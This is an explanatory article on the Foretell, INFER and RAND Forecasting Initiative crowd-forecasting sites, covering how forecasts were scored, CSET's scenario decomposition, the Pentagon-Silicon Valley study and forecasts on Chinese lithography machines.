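# Crowd forecasting for technology policy: Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

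## How crowd forecasts are made and scored, and why a think tank wanted them

Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative were three successive public websites where volunteers estimated the probability of events in technology, security and world politics for people who make or study US policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened Foretell in June 2020. Foretell became INFER, based at the University of Maryland, in January 2022. RAND, a large nonprofit research institute, took over INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which had closed by August 2026. RAND keeps a read-only archive covering all three sites, with 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of them scored.

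### From a question to a crowd forecast

According to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, one question on INFER in its first months was whether Republika Srpska, the Serb-led part of Bosnia-Herzegovina, would secede by the following April. Another was what a ton of aluminum would cost on June 1. Each question on these sites came with a background section that set out in advance how the staff would resolve it, or settle the answer. Usually the section named an authoritative source, such as a well-known database. Otherwise it explained how the staff would treat borderline cases. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) and RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) both give the team running the site "sole discretion" over resolution.

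Forecasters needed no background in the subject. They picked the questions they liked, gave a probability from 0 to 100%, and added a rationale, a few lines on why they had chosen that number and what they had read. RAND used these rationales in its reports to government officials, so it barred forecasters from pasting in chatbot text unless they attributed it and added their own analysis. Staff asked forecasters to update their forecasts several times a month. If someone forecast twice in a day, only the last forecast counted. In 2022 forecasters could not leave a question after forecasting on it, but by 2024 they could, and their scoring on that question stopped the day they left.

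The site then combined everyone's current numbers into a crowd forecast. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), the Maryland laboratory that hosted INFER, gives an example in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*. Three people put the chance of a canceled 2022 Olympics at 80%, 65% and 90%, and the crowd forecast is their average, about 78%. Both platforms' FAQs describe starting with a plain average and later moving to methods that give more weight to people with good records. The wording is the same in 2022 and 2024, so either the change had not yet happened or nobody had updated the page.

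A crowd forecast differs from an opinion poll, which records what a representative sample of people think or want at one moment. Forecasters don't have to be a representative sample and are asked only what will happen, and the forecast changes whenever one of them revises an estimate. A crowd forecast also differs from a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on an outcome and the price serves as the probability.

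Averaging helps because people err in different directions and some of the errors cancel. ARLIS repeats the standard illustration, Francis Galton's from 1906, in which the median guess of visitors to a fair came very close to the true weight of an ox. Errors don't cancel when everyone errs in the same direction. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman gives an example from INFER, which asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. After the ruling junta posted new election rules and announced plans to test voting machines, some forecasters doubled their forecasts, and the crowd forecast rose from 35% on February 10 to 58% on March 6. No further sign of an election followed, and by December 11 forecasts were roughly zero. One of Hickman's fellow forecasters attributed the mistake to getting caught up in everyone else's updates, which can happen on any site that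 shows people the crowd's forecast before they enter their own.

### Keeping score

Once a question resolves, the platform scores every forecast on it with the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters also use. Take each possible answer, subtract 1 from its probability if it came true and 0 if it did not, square the result, and add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

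On a yes/no question this comes to 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. For a question that stays open for weeks, the score is the average over the days when the person had a forecast in force. Some publications, including Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, use a version that counts only one side of a yes/no question and gives half the figure, so anyone comparing scores across publications has to check which version each one uses.

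A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a person chose, since some are far harder than others. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes the usual remedy of adjusting scores for difficulty. These platforms did this by comparing each person's score with the crowd's on the same question, and a result below zero means the person did better than the crowd. They ranked people on their leaderboards by this result, which they called at various times the Accuracy Score, Net Brier Points or the relative Brier score.

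Suppose the crowd is at 70% and one forecaster is at 90%.

| | Crowd at 70% | Forecaster at 90% | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Event does not happen | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | +0.64 |

The forecaster could lose four times as much as they could gain, so the bolder forecast beats the crowd's on average only if the event's true chance is above 80%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The expected relative score is −0.08 if the true chance is 90%, and +0.08 if it is 70%, as the crowd forecast.

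To "beat the crowd" on a leaderboard meant to score better than the median forecaster. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, studied the scoring formula used by Cultivate Labs, whose software ran all three sites. For each day, the formula subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from each forecaster's own. On a yes/no question, that median score is in effect the score of the median forecast. The crowd forecast that visitors saw, however, began as a mean. The mean and median are often close. In ARLIS's Olympics example, the mean is 78% and the median 80%.

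The formula also multiplies the result by the share of the question's duration during which the person had an active forecast. Someone who held the 90% forecast for only the last 25 of 100 days would earn −0.04 instead of −0.16. This rewards people for being right early, which is desirable, but also penalizes them for being wrong early. In an example from Schuler and colleagues, two people put 25% on something that happened, one from the first day and the other from the second. The first person gets the worse score despite having had less information.

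Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a more serious fault. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The plain Brier score is proper, and the weighting by time breaks it. Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks; if it has not happened by then it never will, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the question closes at once, and those two weeks are its whole life, so a low forecast costs the full penalty. If it does not happen, the same two weeks are 2/52 of the question's life, and a high forecast costs almost nothing. A forecaster who enters p at first and zero afterwards wants to minimize

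0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and the minimum is at about 74%. A person who believes 10% does best by entering 74%.

Many policy questions have this shape, such as whether a leader will leave office by some date or whether two governments will sign a deal. At least one strong forecaster on Foretell had noticed the effect on scores. Under a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds by January 2025, they wrote, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", and added that a negative answer was years away and would not matter by then. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that most distortion is deliberate. People may simply learn from their scores. In either case, early crowd forecasts on such questions may be too high.

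Foretell also ranked people by the sum of their relative scores over all questions, so volume counted along with accuracy. The winning team of 2020, which became known as Samotsvety, scored −0.912 against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259 against −0.889 for the next team, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. The margins are wide, but the totals don't measure how much better the team was on a typical question. Sempere was a member of the team, so the paper's criticism of the scoring came from someone who was winning under it. Ranking by the average instead discourages people from answering questions where they can improve on the crowd only slightly. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, a person who knows for certain that it will not happen improves on the crowd by only 0.005 by answering 0%, and does better for their average by skipping the question.

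### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because we learn almost nothing about calibration from one event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* compares two imaginary people who are both perfectly calibrated. One always forecasts with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.32. The other, who knows more, always forecasts with 93% confidence and is right 93% of the time, for a better score of about 0.13. Someone who answers 50% to every question in a set where half the events happen is also perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless. A policymaker wants forecasts that are calibrated and also differ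 from the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind have happened before.

### The tournament behind the idea

The case for crowd forecasting rested on a competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran ACE from 2011 to 2015 to test ways of estimating the likelihood of geopolitical events between a month and a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Tetlock had been running forecasting tournaments since 1984 and had published a book in 2005 on how poorly experts do in them. The team recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them and combined their judgments. By Hickman's account, it won the first two years so easily that IARPA canceled the remaining competitions.

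Several things seem to have helped. Training in probability and common biases improved forecasts, and teams that argued over their numbers did better than individuals working alone. The project also had the top 2% or so of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, work together. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The project also moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%, so that 70% might become 85%.

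Sempere and Lawsen show that an improper scoring rule can reward that last step even when it makes forecasts worse. They estimate that the unearned advantage could be 10 to 20%. They also cite Good Judgment's own figure that its superforecasters were 35 to 72% more accurate than any rival team, a large enough margin that Good Judgment would still have won.

The evidence is weaker for a more famous claim. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) told Foretell's users that superforecasters had consistently outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Hickman notes that researchers still dispute this, because the advantage may come from how each side's forecasts were combined. He adds that Tetlock's early work found experts to be poor forecasters but never compared them with the later superforecasters. So ACE is good evidence that training and selecting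 amateurs and combining their forecasts can produce much better results than an ordinary crowd, but weaker evidence that a government should prefer them to its own analysts.

Pineda also interviewed some of the best performers on Foretell's first 20 scored questions. They said they started from a base rate before considering the particulars of the case, and updated their forecasts often, mostly by a few points. Both habits match the research from ACE, though interviews with top performers alone can't show whether weaker forecasters did anything different.

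The projects share people as well as methods. Jason Matheny worked at IARPA during ACE, became the agency's director in 2015, was running CSET when Foretell opened, and was president of RAND when it took over INFER. Tetlock advised on Foretell's first report. Cultivate Labs built and operated the site under all three names. Its chief executive, Adam Siegel, and its director of professional services, Vanessa Pineda, worked on the site from the Georgetown period on. Hickman began as a volunteer on Foretell in 2020 and later joined INFER's paid group of proven forecasters.

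### Precise questions and important ones

CSET opened Foretell to inform policy arguments. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that these arguments are largely disagreements about predictions, in which one side expects a measure to work and the other expects it to backfire. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) listed some predictions then in circulation, including that the United States and China were entering a new Cold War and that the pandemic would expose the brittleness of Xi Jinping's rule. Much policy depends on whether such claims are true, but nobody could score them because the people making them had not said what would prove them wrong.

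Questions specific enough to score tend to be narrow. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) acknowledged this limit in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*: "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions." In *Future Indices*, CSET's first report on the project, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) gave two reasons why big questions are hard to forecast. They concern events three to seven years away, while forecasts are most accurate over short periods, and they concern things like "U.S.-China tensions" that no one can observe directly. Forecasters can predict how much the two countries will trade next year, but trade is an imperfect measure of tensions because it may fall in a recession or grow while relations sour.

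CSET tried a remedy that Tetlock had proposed, which was to ask clusters of small questions that would each resolve cleanly and together bear on a large one. CSET's version, which the platforms called decomposition, broke a scenario into the trends that should precede it, and each trend into quantities that people could forecast over the next three to 18 months. Foretell then compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection of past data to see where the crowd expected a break from the trend.

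Breaking a large question into smaller ones shifts the difficulty to combining the answers. Hickman ran into this problem when estimating the chance that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, a far bigger question than any on Foretell. Multiplying the estimates for one plausible set of steps gave 16.1%. Using a colleague's equally plausible set, Hickman got 1.7%.

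## 2020–2021: Foretell and the attempt to forecast large policy questions

CSET launched Foretell to address what the technology and security landscape would look like in 2025, a question nobody could score. By October 2020, about 1,000 people had registered as forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. The first season's leaderboard listed 646 people, according to Sempere (2021) in *Forecasting Newsletter*. By the start of April 2021, CSET was offering $200 a month to each of 50 people with proven records, whom it called Pro Forecasters.

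### Three worlds and five steps

Four days after the launch, *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described three scenarios that differed in US–China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry.

- **Domestic & Securitized:** Tensions rise and the AI industry declines. The economy never recovers from the pandemic, trade between the two countries nearly ends, and defense money replaces private funding for speculative AI work.
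- **Virtually Integrated:** Tensions ease, AI booms, and tech companies hire remote workers all over the world.
- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** Tensions rise and AI booms anyway. Washington and the tech industry fight over trade, foreign talent and defense work.

They left out a world in which both tensions and the AI industry subside, which the experts they consulted thought unlikely. Each of the other three worlds calls for different policies, and preparing for all of them is expensive, so a policymaker would like to know which is most likely.

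Page and colleagues did the decomposition in *Future Indices* in five steps. They first picked warning trends, called predictors, for each scenario, and then chose metrics for each predictor. For rising US–China tensions, the metrics included trade between the countries, the share of O visas (for people of "extraordinary" ability) going to Chinese nationals, Americans' opinion of China, and how often Japanese jets responded to Chinese military aircraft. Third, they showed forecasters each metric's past values and asked them to predict future ones. Fourth, they compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from exponential smoothing, an algorithm that extends past data by giving recent values more weight. Finally, they averaged the differences across metrics.

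They called the difference between a value and the projection its trend departure, and divided it by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval:

Trend departure = (value − projected value) / width of the 95% interval

The division puts all the metrics on one scale. A $50 billion gap is a bigger surprise in a stable series than in a volatile one. For US–China trade in goods in 2020, the interval was $151 billion wide.

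| | Trade in 2020 | Distance from projection | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $635 billion | – | – |
| Crowd forecast | $510 billion | −$125 billion | −0.8 |
| Actual | $560 billion | −$75 billion | −0.5 |

The crowd forecast −0.8 and the actual value was −0.5, so it expected too steep a fall. Its error of 0.3 was still smaller than the projection's error of 0.5.

On this scale, one surprise makes the next look smaller because it widens the intervals for later years. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, a very large departure of 1.5 because the series had been steady until then. The crowd forecast that trade in 2021 would be $142 billion below projection, but with the wider intervals, this bigger gap was a departure of only 0.9.

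The October 2020 results looked like this:

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | for | against | for |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | +0.2 | for | against | for |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | against | for | for |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | for | against | not used |
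| Remote tech work | +5.2 | against | for | not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance scenarios were close to equally likely, with commercial AI investment mildly favoring the latter.

They averaged metrics into predictors but declined to average predictors into a score for each scenario, because errors in choosing and weighting the predictors would accumulate. An equally weighted average would have put Virtually Integrated well ahead, at about 0.9 against 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, purely because of remote work. They were right to distrust such a score. But the project was meant to connect measurable trends to large scenarios, and without a score that step still depended on the analysts' judgment.

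### Sixteen metrics against an algorithm

In March 2021 CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with the projection on the 16 metrics that had resolved by then. The crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. If differences smaller than 0.1 count as ties, the crowd did better on nine metrics, worse on two and tied on five.

A version of the same article on CSET's website reports worse results: 0.34 against 0.56, with eight wins, three losses and five ties. In that version the crowd badly overestimated Pentagon spending on AI, whereas in the Foretell version AI contracts came in above the trend, much as the crowd had predicted. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, the question on those contracts ended on April 1, nine days after the article appeared, so the better result is probably a later correction.

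About two-thirds of the crowd's advantage over the algorithm came from three metrics: remote software jobs, O visas for Chinese nationals, and news articles about privacy and security. On the other 13, the average error was roughly 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the algorithm. For remote jobs, the crowd forecast a departure of 1.7, and the actual departure was 1.6. The forecasters knew about the pandemic, while the algorithm had only past numbers.

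The crowd did badly on facial recognition. It expected funding for facial recognition companies and negative press coverage of the technology to stay near their trends, but both fell well below. CSET took this as a sign that conventional wisdom had overestimated how big an issue the technology would become. These questions counted as ties with the trend projection, because the crowd's forecasts were close to the projection and had about the same error. The crowd's two losses to the projection were on funding for private tech companies and the percentage of computer vision papers.

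CSET advised caution about these results because the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions had stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. Staff recalculated the cases where this was most likely, using earlier forecasts, and found no material difference. They said they would close questions sooner in future.

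The test is decent evidence that people who follow the news can tell when a trend is about to break, which is useful for an early warning system. It is much weaker evidence that the crowd knows anything a policy analyst doesn't, since analysts follow the news too. *Future Indices* had promised a comparison with subject-matter experts, but this test didn't include one.

The algorithm was also a weak baseline in 2020. On two of the 16 metrics, the outcome differed from the algorithm's projection by more than the full width of its 95% interval. In the trade example, simply repeating the 2019 figure would have beaten both the algorithm and the crowd, because trade was about $560 billion in both years.

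### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET's next attempt started from what policymakers disagreed about. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, argued that forecasts are useless to policymakers if the questions don't match how they think about an issue. A bare number is also hard to interpret. An official told that there is a 7% chance of conflict in the South China Sea may not know whether to be more or less worried than before.

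Page's test case was the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Google employees had protested in 2018 against the company's work for the Pentagon, and people still disagreed about how deep the rift was. Page recruited experts and officials with a professional interest in the question, whom the platforms call "stakeholders", from the Pentagon, industry and academia. Not all of them accepted that there was a rift. One participant, Jack Poulson, was from Tech Inquiry, whose own analysis found "a diversity of contracting postures" among tech companies and no systemic divide from Washington.

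In interviews, Page asked stakeholders what a better or worse relationship would look like. Page also asked them to imagine that in five years it had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. From their answers, Page drew two measures of the relationship, contracts and the Pentagon's access to tech talent, and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and employee protests. Nineteen metrics served as proxies for these measures and factors. Seventeen stakeholders gave their own forecasts in a survey, and by early November 2021, 382 people on Foretell had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

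Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page looked for forecasts on which the ten optimists differed from the other seven and found three statistically significant differences.

| Metric, forecast for 2024 | Ten optimists | Other seven | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military | 28% | 31% | 31% |
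| Annual revenue of the five largest tech companies | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Those companies' annual Pentagon contracts | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd sided with the less hopeful group on all three. With 19 metrics and only 17 people, though, about one significant difference would turn up by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The crowd was less pessimistic than the stakeholders about employee protests. It put the chance of one against Pentagon work at a big tech company in the next year at 25%, while the stakeholders' average was 46%. Individual stakeholders' estimates ranged from 8% to 95% (Page and Aiken, 2021, *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*). On some metrics the crowd also had newer information, such as figures showing a jump in tech fundraising that came out after the stakeholders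 had answered.

The stakeholders also disagreed about how a stronger US tech sector would affect the relationship. Four, all of them optimists, thought it would improve the relationship, and five thought it would make it worse. The crowd's forecasts of tech companies' revenue could not settle which group was right.

Stakeholders often worried in the interviews that Americans would trust the military less if it used a lethal autonomous weapon, and one of the 19 metrics came from this concern. CSET asked whether the US military would acknowledge, within the next four quarters, using an autonomously operated drone to identify and attack a person. The rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) required a statement from someone with authority to speak on the matter. The drone also had to meet the Red Cross definition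 of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Each quarter the one-year window moved forward, which in effect started a new question.

The optimists gave this a 7% chance and the other stakeholders 16%, for an average of 10%. The crowd's forecast was 17% in early November, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived page for the project shows an undated forecast of 24%. Several forecasters reasoned that Russia or China would use such a weapon first and the United States would respond in kind. Page took the crowd's higher number as a sign that distrust would grow and the relationship with Silicon Valley would worsen as a result. A gap of seven percentage points is weak evidence for that, because the military would have to use the weapon and admit it, the public would have to lose trust as a result, and tech companies would have to respond by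 pulling back. The question closed on January 29, 2022, and an administrator voided it, so the forecasts were never tested.

Page thought the exercise had worked as a proof of concept and suggested three uses for it. Stakeholders could focus on their real disagreements. They could also reconsider forecasts that were far from everyone else's. For instance, anyone who thought China would probably fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months would see that the stakeholders' average was 24% and the crowd's was 15%. Finally, a written record helps people notice surprises, even if they don't trust the crowd. The new fundraising figures were well above what any stakeholder had expected, and perhaps nobody would have noticed without the survey.

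Page also conceded that some of the things that mattered most to the stakeholders, including AI regulation and the Pentagon's culture, were hard to measure. The proposed next step was conditional forecasting, in which the crowd estimates what will happen if the government adopts a policy and what will happen if it does not. Foretell had already tried conditional questions in 2020, asking about Chinese O visas if Trump won the election and if Biden won. Page never surveyed the stakeholders again, so the study doesn't show whether the crowd's forecasts changed anyone's mind.

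### The scenarios after 2025

Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest of the three worlds to what happened. The AI industry boomed, contrary to Domestic & Securitized. Virtually Integrated was wrong about China. Trade tensions with China were high in June 2025, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the total value of US-China trade in goods* (2025). US exports to China fell to between $22 billion and $26 billion in the second quarter of that year, from $33.9 billion a year earlier, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the value of US exports to China*.

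So CSET's early reading slightly favored the scenario that proved right. It is hard to say how much credit CSET deserves, because it never gave any of the three scenarios a probability. Someone could have picked the same one in 2020 by assuming that the rivalry with China and the growth of AI would both continue.

The metrics were poor guides to the scenarios. Remote software work rose almost exactly as the crowd had predicted in the 2021 test, yet CSET had treated it as a predictor of the Virtually Integrated scenario. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021) records that trade with China recovered in 2022 to between $650 billion and $775 billion, a range to which the crowd had given only a 30% chance. Under CSET's scheme, that recovery would have counted as a sign of easing tensions.

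The scenario that came closest also included a growing conflict between the tech industry and the Pentagon, for which the evidence is mixed. Google was already seeking a large Pentagon cloud contract in November 2021 (Fortune, 2021). When its employees objected to a Pentagon AI contract in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that they had less leverage than in 2018, after layoffs and a company crackdown on internal communication. The ten optimists in Page's study may have been right about the direction of the relationship, but this evidence covers only one company.

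Every forecast underestimated the share of Americans who would have only "some" or "very little" confidence in the military, though the crowd and the less hopeful stakeholders came closer than the others. The forecasts ranged from 28% to 31%, but the actual share in June 2024 was 38%, according to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*.

Page and Aiken said in 2021 that they would be able to compare the stakeholders' and the crowd's forecasts with the outcomes as questions resolved. The questions on military confidence and Pentagon contracts closed in January 2022, the month Foretell moved to Maryland. That was more than two years before the 2024 figures existed. CSET does not appear to have published a comparison of the forecasts with the outcomes, or any check of its 2025 scenarios.

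## 2022–2026: INFER, RAND and what governments did with the forecasts

CSET wrote Foretell's questions and then looked for officials who could use the answers. INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) was to involve officials from the start. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, told forecasters that US policymakers would define the questions and that the results would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions". Russell was chief scientist at ARLIS, the Maryland laboratory that does intelligence and security research with Pentagon funding. The early questions were to cover US competitiveness in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and the effects of climate change.

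### The second platform

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, provided the money. In September 2021, it recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms, the public site and one that seems to have been for people inside government. It is unclear what became of the second platform.

ARLIS described plans for a Crowd Security and Intelligence Forecasting Tool, which would collect forecasts from experts with security clearances across several agencies for use in intelligence reports. In an August 2022 FAQ, which RAND later hosted, the INFER team wrote as if separate platforms for people inside and outside government already existed. But when the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced the move from Maryland, it said INFER had hoped to expand to classified sites in the future. Both statements could be true if the government platform was unclassified. No public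 source shows that a classified site ever opened, and the 2024 announcement suggests that none had.

A classified site would have let officials ask questions without revealing what worries them, as public questions often do, and let analysts use secret information in their forecasts. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, urged the US National Intelligence Council to set up both a classified and an unclassified platform, potentially open to allies.

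But keeping forecasts secret doesn't guarantee that people will read them. US intelligence agencies had run an internal site, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which has since closed. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found through interviews that finished intelligence reports cited that market and the ACE tournament about twice a year. They called the effect on intelligence reporting "negligible".

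### Iran, Britain and the move to RAND

In 2023 INFER held workshops on Iran with experts from inside and outside the US intelligence and defense agencies, according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023). They used decomposition, as CSET had, to break down Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon and its influence over armed groups in the region. INFER then sent out periodic reports on the forecasts. By October these included forecasters' rationales, summarized by a language model, and in November INFER added a heatmap showing which way each forecast pointed on the larger issue. It also decomposed threats to semiconductor supply chains and gave analysts reports for monitoring the warning signs.

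The same year, INFER worked with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting program, which had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. Both sites posted the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, as INFER (2023) announced in *INFER and UK Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment launch collaboration*. Comparing a mostly public crowd with a government crowd in this way could have been valuable. INFER later reported having gained "comparative insight", but neither program appears to have published the scores.

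INFER made a smaller comparison at the Phoenix Challenge, a Pentagon-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. Attendees and forecasters on the site answered the same questions about AI and misinformation. INFER reported "striking differences" in how the two groups saw the immediate risks, but did not say which group was right. It said the differences led to more discussion at the event.

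RAND took over INFER in February 2024. It did not name a new funder when it announced the move, and described Open Philanthropy's money as seed funding. Unlike Maryland, RAND had a large staff of policy researchers who could use forecasts in their own work, and it hired six Pro Forecasters to help them do so. People made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

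### Where the forecasts went

| Type of use | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forecasts delivered to officials or government analysts | Reports on Iran and semiconductor supply chains (2023); forecasts on Syria, the South China Sea, Chinese AI and economic crises, for a US government stakeholder whom RAND did not name (2024) |
| Forecasts used in research or a publication | RAND's report on Chinese lithography (2026); research on Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election; planned commentaries on African security |
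| Decisions changed by a forecast | None found |

No published account credits a forecast from INFER or the RAND Forecasting Initiative with changing a decision. When the British collaboration began, Russell said both platforms had had a positive impact on policy and decision-making, but gave no example. RAND's overview mostly describes how forecasts would be used later, to inform commentaries or proposed policy actions.

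Some influence may have stayed private, since officials seldom explain what persuaded them and intelligence analysts often can't. But Russell had promised forecasters events about how their work was "directly informing policy", and both platforms were trying to attract government clients, so they had good reason to publicize a success, even an anonymous one. The most likely explanation is that clear successes were rare or that nobody kept track of them.

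### Paid forecasters against the crowd

INFER selected 85 Pro Forecasters from 26 countries for its 2023 season, and RAND had 50 in 2024. RAND reported that its Pros did better than the crowd. This suggests some skill, because the Pros were chosen partly for past accuracy, and an advantage that came from luck should have faded in the next season.

The size of the advantage is much harder to judge. For 2023, INFER reported only that the Pros had improved their relative Brier score by 0.447 points over the season, without saying whether they beat the crowd. If this was a running total that started from zero, like the leaderboard scores, they did beat it, but perhaps by very little on each question. INFER did not say how many questions went into the figure. Over 40 questions, for example, it would come to 0.011 per question, which is about what a forecaster gains by answering 71% instead of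 70% on a yes/no question when the event happens. For 2024, RAND published a chart of the Pros' cumulative score, which fell (improved) as questions resolved, and wrote that they had beaten the crowd "consistently".

Some of the Pros' advantage may also have come from effort. INFER paid them a few hundred dollars a month to forecast regularly, while up to 40% of all its forecasters in 2023 never updated an original forecast. Pros who updated often could use news that came out after many of the crowd's forecasts were made. Officials would still be right to prefer the Pros' forecasts, but a fairer test of skill would compare them only with other people's recent forecasts.

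The crowd's best-known miss from this period is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. In 2022 INFER asked whether the World Health Organization would declare monkeypox an international emergency. The crowd put the chance at 30% and was lowering its forecast before the WHO declared one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* noted in a post-mortem that events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

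### Two questions about Chinese chip machines

The best-documented use of RAND's forecasts concerned lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market. Its immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water, can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometer generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML has sold commercially, make the most advanced chips. The United States has used export controls to keep the best machines out of China, so it matters how soon China can build its own.

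Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, developed two questions with the forecasting team, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative published in 2024:

- Will a Chinese organization produce immersion DUV machines capable of handling at least 140 wafers an hour before January 1, 2026?
- Will a Chinese organization produce or sell EUV machines capable of handling at least 90 wafers an hour before January 1, 2030?

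Dang planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and use the results in proposing policy. The site stopped taking forecasts on November 30, 2024, and did not score either question, because the stakeholders were interested in a longer period than the site normally scored. Forecasters therefore had no points at stake. They also could not update their forecasts during the 13 months before the DUV deadline, although frequent updating is one of the main advantages of a forecasting site.

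RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compared the crowd with a Delphi panel. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts make separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the Delphi group was slightly more accurate, and both groups named similar factors as important. The report recommended collecting more data and training forecasters.

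"Slightly more accurate" can't mean much here, because only the DUV deadline had passed when the report came out, leaving one outcome to score. The answer was almost certainly no, which would make the lower probability the more accurate forecast. A Chinese company had an immersion machine in testing at the chipmaker SMIC from September 2025, but The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported the start of manufacturing only in July 2026.

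Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Delphi panel had said 5% and the crowd 10%. The panel would get the better Brier score, 0.005 against 0.02. But the crowd would have expected a "no" 90% of the time and the panel 95% of the time, so seeing one barely separates them:

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The result is weak evidence that the panel had the better forecast, and should raise our odds of that by only 6%. Somebody who knew nothing about lithography and answered 0% would have scored better than both groups. Even if the true chance were 5% every time, it would typically take about 180 separate questions like this one for the evidence to favor the panel by 20 to 1. The EUV question will add one more outcome in 2030, but it is closely related to this one.

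Another problem with the design is that the expert panel and the crowd, which anyone could join, differed in both knowledge and procedure, so even a large gap in accuracy would not show which of these caused it. The more useful finding may be that the two groups named similar factors, because an analyst who needs a list of things to watch could apparently get much the same one from either.

### When is a machine a machine?

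In June 2026, AI Futures Project published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate. The paper calls the forecasts from RAND and Metaculus, another forecasting site, useful but sensitive to how the questions are worded. Its one example is a Metaculus question about a "fully functional" EUV machine, which a single prototype might satisfy years before China can make chips in quantity with such machines.

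RAND's questions are stricter, since a crude prototype would not process 140 wafers an hour. But their headline wording doesn't require Chinese parts, a minimum number of machines, a given fineness of printed circuits, or a factory that uses the machines. These details matter to anyone deciding whether export controls still work.

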